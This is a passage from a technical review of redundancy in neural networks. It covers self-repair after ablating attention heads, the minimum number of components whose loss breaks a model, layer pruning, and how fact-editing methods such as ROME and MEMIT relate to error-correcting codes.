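The example in the proof by Gong and colleagues has this form. The backup adds (1 − *q*) to the answer, so *q* corresponds to λ, the own value is 1, and γ is −1. The proof requires a contribution that vanishes in the intact model, but not a switch.

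Real units come close to this case. The table uses the fitted values of Ahmad and colleagues for three units in Mistral-7B to calculate their contributions with and without the core signal:

| Unit | Own | γ | Intact model | Signal removed | How it would look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in layer 31 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | Suppression that weakens |
| Neuron in layer 24 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | Dormant backup |
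| Part of a head in layer 22 | 0.302 | −0.083 | 0.219 | 0.302 | Active helper that grows |

All three are counterweights, because the term depends only on the sign of γ. Whether a counterweight opposes, supports or has no effect on the right answer in the intact model also depends on its own value. The law therefore does not imply that every backup opposes the right answer before a component is removed, and the eight backups in GPT-2 small did not oppose it as a group.

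In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured weaker suppression separately from the other responses. When they removed the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing less, all the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalization for the remaining 0.14 or so. The 0.51 is a net figure that could include weaker suppression by MLP neurons, so it does not show how much came from components that actively supplied the name.

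Partial damage is the best test of whether the backups act like a switch. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in four equal steps, and the size of the backups' outputs rose to 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 percent above the original. Each step added nearly the same amount, as expected from a steady response, so their own data support the linear account.

Findings about head 6 in layer 10 still conflict. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found that it hardly responded, with a slope of −0.012 that was not reliably different from zero.

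The methods differ in ways that could matter. Ahmad and colleagues altered only two name movers, and they changed which name these heads wrote instead of silencing them. A backup that responds only to whether a name has been written would react to silencing the heads but not to swapping the name. However, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages that still indicated a name was being written, and the backups took over anyway. Applying both methods to the same three heads would help settle the question.

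### Comparison with a decoder

The partial ablations by Gong and colleagues also provide a way to check whether the model recovers fully up to a threshold, as a decoder would, or only in proportion to the damage. The three name movers have a combined direct effect of about 2.52, so removing a quarter of their output should cost about 0.63 if nothing compensates. Comparing such predictions with the measured losses gives the share that the model restored:

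| Output removed | Margin | Measured loss | Loss without compensation | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | | | |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.081 | 0.63 | 87% |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.142 | 1.26 | 89% |
| 75% | 2.398 | 0.185 | 1.89 | 90% |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.226 | 2.52 | 91% |

The model restored a large and nearly constant share at every level. The first step caused a larger loss than any later one, whereas a decoder would have restored everything after that step, when the damage was smallest. The averages therefore fit proportional compensation better than decoding.

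These figures are averages over many prompts, which could hide thresholds. If a backup switched on at a different level of damage for each prompt, the average could still change smoothly. Rushing and Nanda found enough variation between tokens to make this plausible. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues report how the model responds to partial damage on single prompts, which is the data needed to check.

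Recovery can also go too far, whereas an error-correcting decoder should return the original message exactly. Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. When the ablated heads had lost 0.5 logits of direct effect, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 and ended up slightly more confident in the right name than before. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12.

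Most of the extra repair in the small model came from suppression weakening after the damage. Its suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin, compared with 0.2 in the largest model, so their suppression has more room to weaken. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of small models overshoot, producing a larger margin for the right name than the final output has, and that later heads subtract the excess. If damage reduces the overshoot, the later heads subtract less. Suppression and overshoot tended to rise and fall together during training, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

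The trend with size also fits poorly with the code hypothesis, because larger models have more room for redundancy but repaired less here. The trend comes from only one task, though, and the Chinchilla model restored about 70 percent on factual prompts despite having 7 billion parameters.

A counterweight also differs from a decoder in that it pushes against the core signal whether that signal is right or wrong. It helps to correct the core neurons when they favour the wrong verdict, but weakens them just as much when they favour the right one, whereas a majority vote leaves a correct message unchanged.

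The backup heads are the best candidates for real redundancy, because they can copy the right name when the name movers are gone. But they copy it from the prompt, which the ablation leaves intact. Several heads can look up the same name there, so the model does not need to store it in several places. Even with all 11 name movers and backups removed, the margin was still about half its original size, and the model preferred the correct name 71 percent of the time. Finding the point where a capability fails completely requires removing many more parts at once.

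Self-repair is therefore good evidence that components can compensate for each other, but not that the weights hold several copies of a fact. In the Hydra experiments, attention layer 20 could have retrieved the same stored fact from the same earlier MLPs as layer 18. Editing experiments can address the separate question of whether facts have several retrieval routes.

Compensation can still interfere with attempts to change a model. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model to 4 bits. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the output lost only 0.54. An edit or unlearning procedure that weakens a few components might likewise change the output less than it changes those components' direct effects. A developer who uses ablation to find those components could underestimate the most important ones.

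### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for self-repair. On this hypothesis, each layer updates the residual stream to reduce the error remaining in the model's prediction. Several layers may be able to make the same correction, and the first to make it leaves less for the others to correct. If an experimenter removes that layer's contribution, the error remains and later layers correct more of it. Self-repair could therefore occur even if the network has not learned an error-correcting code and was not damaged during training.

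On the Mary-and-John task, earlier heads would write a signal that a name is needed. The name movers would respond by copying "Mary" and perhaps also signal that the name had been supplied. If they were removed, the name would still be needed, and the backups would respond to the original signal. This would explain why self-repair occurs in a model trained without dropout and why the response grows with how much is lost. Recovery could still be incomplete, since the later heads have other functions and may be less suited to this one.

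Some evidence supports this account. Backup heads copy names in ordinary text even without any ablation, so they do more than compensate for missing heads. They also began to copy names when researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda fed some heads' own outputs back into their inputs. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, which is consistent with a head that does less when its output is already present, and the reduction grew with the strength of the added signal. Other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis does not obviously predict.

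The hypothesis does not fit every component. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that other heads do not seem to repair the loss of previous-token heads, which look at the token just before the current one, or induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Measurements by Gong and colleagues are consistent with this. Removing the induction heads involved in the Mary-and-John task reduced the margin of 2.57 by 1.34, and removing the heads that steer the name movers away from "John" reduced it by 1.31. Removing the name movers themselves reduced it by 0.28.

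These differences make sense if later layers can repeat only the final steps of a computation. A later head can copy a name from the prompt if earlier heads have identified which name to copy. When the earlier heads are removed, the later ones receive worse input and cannot correct it on their own. An error-correcting code for the whole task would also have to protect those earlier steps.

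## Distance and failure thresholds when many components are removed

GPT-2 small usually still ranked the correct name higher without its name movers and backup heads, but removing a smaller set of other heads might make it fail. A network's distance, which determines how much damage it can always withstand, depends on the most harmful removals rather than typical ones.

### Distance in a network

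Distance is the smallest number of components whose removal makes a capability fail, so measuring it requires stating the score below which the capability counts as failed. The result also depends on what counts as a component. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) reports that the accuracy of VGG16, an older image-recognition network, collapses after about 98 percent of the individual weights are removed, but after only about 90 percent if whole structural units are removed at once.

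Whether a set of weights is fatal also depends on the score. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set two weights of the language model OLMo-7B to zero. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell only from 73 to 61 percent. The two weights are a fatal set if the score is perplexity, but not if it is ARC-Easy with a pass mark of 50 percent.

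The ablation method can also change the failure threshold. Setting a neuron to zero can inject a false signal, as the tests on true and false statements showed, so a model may fail after fewer removals than if researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for small sets of neurons whose removal makes the model fail. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when the input was noisy, then set them to zero in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model.

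Such a search gives only an upper bound, so finding a fatal set of four neurons proves that the distance is at most four. Proving that it is exactly four would require showing that no set of three is fatal. The smallest Llama model in the study has about 62 million neurons by the researchers' count, so there are about 4 × 10²² sets of three to rule out.

The bound may also be loose. The search needed 13 neurons in Phi-3-mini, but Subramanian and colleagues raised that model's perplexity 374-fold by zeroing six weights. Each weight feeds only one neuron, so six or fewer neurons might have been enough.

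Codes present the same difficulty. Vardy (1997), in *The Intractability of Computing the Minimum Distance of a Code*, proved that finding the minimum distance of a general linear code, whose symbols are sums of message symbols, is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every such code. Engineers can choose codes whose distance they can prove, but training does not produce such a proof for a network.

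Researchers also cannot find the distance by testing components one at a time and adding up the effects. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing one layer changes the input to all later layers, so the harm from removing two layers generally differs from the sum of the harms from removing each one alone.

### Why random damage overstates distance

Suppose ten components each add 0.5 to the margin for the right answer, for a total of 5.0, and the model gives that answer as long as the margin exceeds 1.0. Removing seven components leaves a margin of 1.5, and removing an eighth reduces it to 1.0, so the distance is 8.

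Now suppose one component supplies 3.5 and the other nine share the remaining 1.5 equally. Removing the large component and three small ones leaves 1.0, so the distance is only 4. Yet removing all nine small ones leaves 3.5, and the answer stays the same. The number of removals needed therefore depends on how the experimenter chooses the components:

| Order of removal | Equal shares | One large, nine small |
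|---|---|---|
| Most harmful first | 8 | 4 |
| Random (average) | 8 | 6.1 |
| Least harmful first | 8 | 10 |

Only the first row gives the distance. Random removal overstates it in the uneven network, because the large component often survives for a while.

The gap between the distance and the random failure threshold can be enormous in a large network. Suppose a model fails only when it loses three particular neurons, so its distance is 3. Removing a random 10 percent of its neurons eliminates all three with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, and removing a random half does so with a probability of about 12.5 percent. In random tests, the model would therefore usually survive the loss of millions of neurons.

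Real codes also tolerate more random damage than their distance guarantees. The seven-bit Hamming code has distance 3, so some sets of three erasures make the message unrecoverable, but the code can recover from 28 of the 35 possible sets.

### Random subsets of a layer

The best-known evidence that random parts of a network are dispensable comes from image models. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs. They kept a random 20 percent of the 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer and trained a new linear readout on them for CIFAR10, a different task with ten kinds of object. This readout's accuracy was within 5 percent of the accuracy of a readout that used the full layer. The researchers call this diffused redundancy, meaning that almost any sufficiently large subset of a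 layer's neurons works about as well as the whole layer.

The number of neurons a network can lose depends on the task. ResNet50 could lose 90 percent of the layer's neurons and keep at least nine tenths of its full-layer accuracy on CIFAR10. It could lose 50 percent for CIFAR100, which has 100 kinds of object, and only 20 percent for a task with 102 kinds of flower.

This test is unusually favourable because the new readout is trained on the available neurons, while the network's own next layer has fixed weights. The experiment therefore shows that the subset retains the information, but not that the original network could still use it.

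A layer can tolerate the loss of many neurons even if none are duplicates. If 2,048 neurons each record a different mixture of the same 100 quantities, almost any 100 of them are enough to recover all the quantities, provided there is no noise. Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this kind of spreading. A random set of *k* neurons did about as well as the *k* directions along which the activations varied most, once *k* was large enough. Training the network to make its neurons less correlated did not remove the effect, but making the layer narrower reduced it. Such a layer does resemble a linear code, which also stores mixtures. But any wide layer that records a few quantities in many combinations would have this property, even if training never rewarded protection against damage.

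Earlier experiments tested networks with their own readouts. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units from a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Removing one of the 20 units in its first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. This resembles the uneven case in the worked example. Removing two units together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests some backup between them.

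In the later study *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed random units from single layers of three image networks. Removing a small share barely changed accuracy. When they removed half of the first layer in a network that read Japanese characters, accuracy fell by 30.9 points for one character class and by 0.4 for another. A single distance for the whole network would hide this difference between classes.

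### Weights, neurons and experts that a model cannot lose

A few parts of a large language model can matter far more than the rest. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight could raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed that removing one to six of these "super weights" ruined each of five models.

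They saw no effect in five other models, but they had chosen the weights there only by size, so those models may still have critical parts. Qin and colleagues raised the perplexity of one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 12 to about 400 by removing 11 neurons.

Qin and colleagues also tested every combination of the four critical neurons they had found in each of two small Llama models. The table shows the range of perplexities for each number of neurons removed:

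| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | about 1,590,000 | about 387,000 |

The model keeps working as long as any one of the four neurons remains, which is strong evidence for the component claim. This is also close to how a code with distance 4 behaves, since it can recover from any three erasures. By contrast, removing up to 1,000 random neurons from models with about 70 billion parameters raised perplexity only gradually.

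However, these neurons may not store anything that resembles a message. The best evidence about what such parts do comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that a few experts produce extremely large activations. These activations create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention whatever the text is about. Removing these experts collapses the sinks and disrupts attention throughout the model.

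Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 90 to 42 percent, while removing randomly chosen experts made almost no difference. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten of 15,677 experts lowered the score on a harder maths test from 97.6 to 4.0 percent, but the model's perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2. In OLMo-7B, by contrast, perplexity rose enormously and accuracy fell modestly.

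An expert's importance can come from a single weight. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports that zeroing one weight in each of the same three Qwen3 experts made the model produce nonsense. Wesel searched three other mixture-of-experts models and found no such weights. Wesel suggests that training methods that balance work among experts prevent any one weight from becoming indispensable, but did not train models to test this.

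The critical signal also seems to vary little with the text. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 passages they tried. A signal that is nearly the same for every passage carries almost no information about any particular one. If the four neurons in the Llama models supply a similar signal, they are more like part of the decoder than a codeword, and destroying them would make stored facts unreadable without erasing the facts.

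If removing four neurons ruins the whole model, no fact in that model can have a distance greater than four, however many copies of it the weights contain. For editing and unlearning, a more useful measure is the size of the smallest set whose removal makes one capability fail while other scores stay above a stated level. This selective distance could be much larger, because it excludes sets that break the whole model.

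Even the upper bounds for general collapse vary widely between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that removing five neurons was enough to cause collapse in LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that handles images and text. With the same method, InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b, which is about the same size, collapsed only when at least 1,200 neurons were removed. The second model may be much more robust, or the search may have missed a smaller set.

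### Removing whole layers

Developers remove layers to make models cheaper to run, so they look for the layers whose removal does the least harm. Their results correspond to the last row of the table in the worked example and can overstate distance even more than results from random removal do.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers whose output was most similar to their input, then briefly retrained the models. As more layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came after the loss of 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models of the time.

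Tasks that need several steps of reasoning fail much earlier. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Losing certain single layers sharply reduced scores in maths and programming, while summarisation usually remained stable. Some models also failed at simple sums with one-token answers, so errors building up over a long solution can't fully explain the failures. For these capabilities, the distance can be as low as one layer.

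*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found a similar weakness in two reasoning models, s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B. They normally do better when they reason for longer, but this benefit broke down after very few layers were removed.

Which layers look redundant also depends on the task researchers use to choose them. Kim and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen3-8B. Average perplexity rose from 16 to 25 when they chose the layers that mattered least for predicting ordinary text, but to about 7,200 when they used the same simple method to choose the layers that mattered least for answering commonsense questions. A layer can therefore be redundant for one task and essential for another, which would be odd if the redundancy came from a code that protected the whole model.

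### Damage curves

In many of these results, removing components does little harm at first and then causes a sudden collapse, which is also how a good code fails. For example, suppose a code turns 500 message bits into 1,000 symbols, each recording whether the sum of a random selection of the bits is odd or even. If 490 symbols are lost, the receiver can recover the whole message 99.9 percent of the time. If 500 are lost, this falls to 29 percent, and if 510 are lost, recovery is impossible because fewer than 500 symbols remain.

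A network can produce a similar curve without any code. Suppose each of 20 layers adds 0.15 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 3.0, and the best wrong answer always scores 1.5. Suppose also that the margin varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. Each removed layer then lowers the average margin by 0.15, and no other layer makes up for it:

| Share removed | Average margin | Right answers | Messages the code recovers |
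|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.6 | 99% | 100% |
| 40% | 0.3 | 88% | 100% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 29% |
| 60% | −0.3 | 12% | 0% |

Accuracy drops abruptly because the model picks the highest-scoring answer, so a steady loss in the correct answer's score doesn't affect accuracy until another answer's score is close. The margin between the two scores distinguishes this steady loss from a threshold effect, because it shrinks from the first removal instead of staying constant until a threshold is reached.

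Summing evidence across layers does not rule out a code, because a majority vote also applies a cut-off to a sum. But each copy in a repetition code carries the whole message, while each of the 20 layers supplies only a small part of the evidence for the answer.

Measurements of the margin in real models support the simpler explanation. Shi, Liu and colleagues removed layers from Llama and Qwen models and measured the margin as the score of the right option minus that of the highest-scoring wrong one (*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, 2026). In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, the margin kept falling as they removed more layers, and accuracy collapsed when the margin crossed zero.

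Shi and colleagues instead argue that the collapse happens because early and middle layers prepare the decision, and removing them prevents the model from reaching it. Some layers matter much more than others. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a scene continues, Llama3-8B scored 72 percent without layer 19 but 47 percent without layer 17. This uneven importance is compatible with a cut-off, and neither explanation requires an error-correcting code.

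The curve in Gromov and colleagues' results also depends heavily on the choice of score. After brief retraining, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily over the same range in which MMLU accuracy collapsed. Without retraining, the loss also rose fairly sharply, so a cut-off between answers cannot be the whole explanation. Errors that grow from layer to layer could account for the rest. If every removed layer multiplied the error by 1.5, removing ten would make it about 58 times as large.

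Performance does not always have a clear failure threshold as components are removed. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) removed between 5 and 35 percent of the neurons in models trained for maths or programming. Performance declined from the start, and more steeply beyond about 15 to 20 percent. Around the same point, the models more often failed to stop generating text.

A sharp collapse can also occur because too few connections remain. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) removed the weakest connections from small image networks in 5,000 steps, retraining after each one. One network that recognised handwritten digits kept working until less than 1 percent of its connections remained. They compare the collapse to percolation, in which a web of links suddenly breaks into separate pieces when it becomes too sparse. Retraining let the remaining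 connections compensate for the removed ones, so the experiment does not measure how redundant the original network was.

The effect of removing the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B is harder to explain by a cut-off between answers, because perplexity is a graded score. Its logarithm, the average loss per token, rose by at most 0.03 with one neuron removed, 0.09 with two and 0.33 with three, but by 11.4 with all four removed. The abrupt change must therefore happen inside the network. Attention heads might work properly only when the combined signal from the four neurons exceeds a certain strength. If so, one neuron would normally be enough to reach it. Researchers could test this by removing three of the neurons and gradually weakening the fourth.

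## Model editing when a fact has several retrieval routes

Editing a single layer nearly always changes a model's answer, at least when the test question resembles the one used for the edit. This is surprising if several places in the weights hold the same fact, because the unedited places could still supply the old answer.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the second of the two weight matrices in an MLP. The first matrix produces the neurons' activations, and the second, *W*, turns them into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. ROME treats the activations as a key that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the output vector as a value that carries facts about it, such as its location in Seattle.

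To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes a key **k** by averaging the activations at the last token of the name over 50 short random contexts. It then searches for a value **v** that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible. Finally, it replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (**v** − *W***k**)(*C*⁻¹**k**)ᵀ / (**k**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**k**),

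where *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying *W*′ by **k** gives exactly **v**. For another key **k**₂, the output changes by a fraction (**k**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**k**₂)/(**k**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**k**) of the full amount, so a subject with a very different key is hardly affected. The update has rank one because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which builds on ROME to write many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME requires the new key to give exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, which in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, are layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on,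 so that each layer contributes about the same amount.

Researchers usually judge edits by three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded questions. Specificity is measured on similar subjects that the edit should not affect. It is the share for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the new one. On CounterFact, a collection of false facts that Meng and colleagues built for such tests, ROME scored 100, 96.4 and 75.4 percent in GPT-2 XL. The unedited model's specificity was 78.1 percent. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9, 88.6 and 73.7 percent, while ROME had fallen to about 50 percent on all three.

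Each score compares the probabilities of two answers. A model can therefore have perfect scores and still hold the old fact in its weights.

### Edits work where the fact does not seem to be

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored internal vectors from an undisturbed run and recorded how much of the answer's probability returned. Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the MLPs that mattered most were those in the middle layers, acting on the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

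In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J individually instead of averaging across them. Many facts seemed to be outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but the edits still worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

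This result may be partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the share explained.

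The problem also occurs with methods other than causal tracing. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), three different methods located fact recall in the same place in a model called Dream, yet edits worked over a much wider range of layers. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several recent studies in which edits to later layers worked better than edits to the early MLPs.

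Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. If causal tracing correctly locates a fact in layer 18, an edit to layer 6 does not change the weights that store it. We therefore cannot tell from a successful edit where a model stores a fact, or in how many places.

### Several sets of layers can produce the same answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched directly for alternative routes. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model that it already answered correctly.

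Hochman and colleagues begin their search by finding the earliest layer after which the model no longer needs to process the subject's name. In their example prompt, "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copy the name's activations at one layer into all later layers and check whether the model still answers "German". Layer 9 is the earliest layer at which this works.

They then look for layers they can skip, using activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". Each layer they keep processes Merkel's name using the output of the previous kept layer, while the skipped layers receive the activations for Gates. At every step, the search skips as many layers as it can without losing the answer "German". Jumping to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 works, and from there the search can go on to layer 8. The resulting set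 of layers, called a path, is enough to produce the answer.

To find an alternative path, they repeat the search without requiring it to finish by the layer found in the first step. This usually gives a longer path that ends much deeper in the model:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
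| Average last layer of first path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths include the initial embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer. For about a third of the facts in each model, a path combining early steps from the first path with late steps from the alternative also worked. The search tries only one sequence of jumps for each path, so it probably missed some paths.

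### Separate copies or shared weights

Hochman and colleagues counted a path as an alternative if it differed from the first one at all, even if the two shared some layers, so an alternative path does not necessarily mean a second copy of the fact. Two copies might seem necessary if the paths had no layers in common, because each layer of these models has its own weights. On average, the alternatives did use deeper layers.

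The paths also cover only what happens at the tokens of the subject's name. Every layer still runs at later tokens, so its weights are available whichever path the name took. Two paths might therefore each deliver just enough information to identify Merkel, with the same weights supplying "German" at later tokens. In Llama, 80.6 percent of the alternative paths needed at least one layer to pass information to later tokens, compared with 50.1 percent of the first paths. About 15 percent of all paths across the two models passed on necessary information as early as the first layer, where the model is unlikely to have worked out the answer.

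It is also unclear whether a model uses the alternative paths when nobody interferes with it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the paths could be useless remnants of training. The depth of the paths depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received Merkel's own earlier activations instead of those for Gates, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, compared with 13.9 before, but their average length hardly changed.

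Hochman and colleagues changed only activations. Their results are good evidence for several retrieval routes, a kind of redundancy that the Hydra effect had already suggested, but not for several copies of the fact in the weights. A more direct test for separate copies would be to damage the weights along one path and check whether the other still gives the answer.

Small models make it easier to compare separate and shared storage. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained models on an artificial set of facts and edited one fact at a time. Niu then tested each model on two-step questions that depended on the edited fact, counting only edits that had changed the direct answer. In a plain transformer, the two-step answer changed correctly in 0 to 3 percent of cases, depending on the training run. In a transformer that read from one shared memory at three depths, the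 figure was 71 to 96 percent. Running the same layers repeatedly, without a separate memory, gave only 4 to 30 percent.

A plain transformer would show this pattern if it kept separate versions of a fact at different depths, because changing one would leave the others unchanged. But it may also have learned to answer some two-step questions without looking up the edited fact. Niu's narrower explanation is that an edit spreads when it changes a store that later steps read again.

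### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, provide the best evidence that the old fact survives an edit. They trained a mask on thousands of edits at once to find a fixed set of positions in the edited matrix where setting the weights to zero would bring back the old answer. The training objective favoured masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights and kept the model's other behaviour close to the original.

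They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is again more probable than the new one:

| Method | Model | Share of layer's edited matrix removed | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% |
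| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2 percent of cases. For kinds of fact absent from its training, the mask reversed 77 percent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama. The same mask works for many different facts, so it cannot contain all their old answers, which must come from the remaining weights.

The figure of 82 percent for GPT-2 XL means that the mask almost completely restores the model's preference for the true answer, since the unedited model prefers it in only about 78 percent of cases on CounterFact as a whole. Other behaviour recovers less well. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask brought it down to 25.7.

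The weights the mask removes had typically changed much less than the rest of the matrix. Zeroing the weights that had changed most also reversed over 90 percent of edits, but this required removing 30 percent of the matrix.

In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT spreads each edit over five layers, but Holmov and colleagues applied the mask only to the last one. If each layer supplied a fifth of the new signal, masking one would leave four fifths of it. The MEMIT result would then mean that either the new answer had only a small lead or the mask does something besides removing part of the edit.

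Holmov and colleagues argue that edits work by producing an unusually strong signal, and that attention heads in later layers respond too strongly to it. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited added 4.55 to the new answer's logit. Before the edit, it added 0.13 to the old answer's logit. Later attention layers also gave the new answer much more support, but later MLPs contributed about as much as before. With the mask in place, the extra support from the attention layers largely disappeared.

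The average probability of the model's answer rose from 0.045 for the original model on old facts to 0.87 for the edited model on new ones. ROME optimizes its value vector to make the new answer probable, so a high probability is unsurprising and does not by itself show suppression. In Llama-3.2, the probability rose about eightfold but stayed around 0.0002, so the new answer can win without being nearly certain.

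Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. The masked positions are therefore important for editing but not necessary, because more than a third of the edits still worked. Repeating the experiment with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer weights available.

### Winning a weighted sum

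One edited layer can outweigh several unedited ones because the layers' contributions to each answer's score are added together. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the old answer's score and nothing to the new answer's. An edit makes one of the layers add 7 to the new answer and nothing to the old. The new answer now wins by 7 to 4, although four of the five layers still support the old one. In the five-copy vote, every copy counts equally, so the edit would have had to change three copies.

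The old answer can also return when the edit is only partly reversed. Halving the edited layer's contribution leaves the new answer with 3.5, less than the old answer's 4, so the model gives the old answer again.

A network that adds up its copies of a fact differs from an error-correcting code in how much influence one damaged copy can have. If five copies of a number are all 10 and someone changes one to 1,000, the median is still 10 but the average rises to 208. A decoder that takes the median of the five can ignore any two wrong copies, however large the errors, but one wrong copy can mislead a decoder that takes the average. Such a network could therefore survive the loss of most of its copies and still have no protection against a strong edit to one, so the success of single-layer edits is not evidence against multiple copies.

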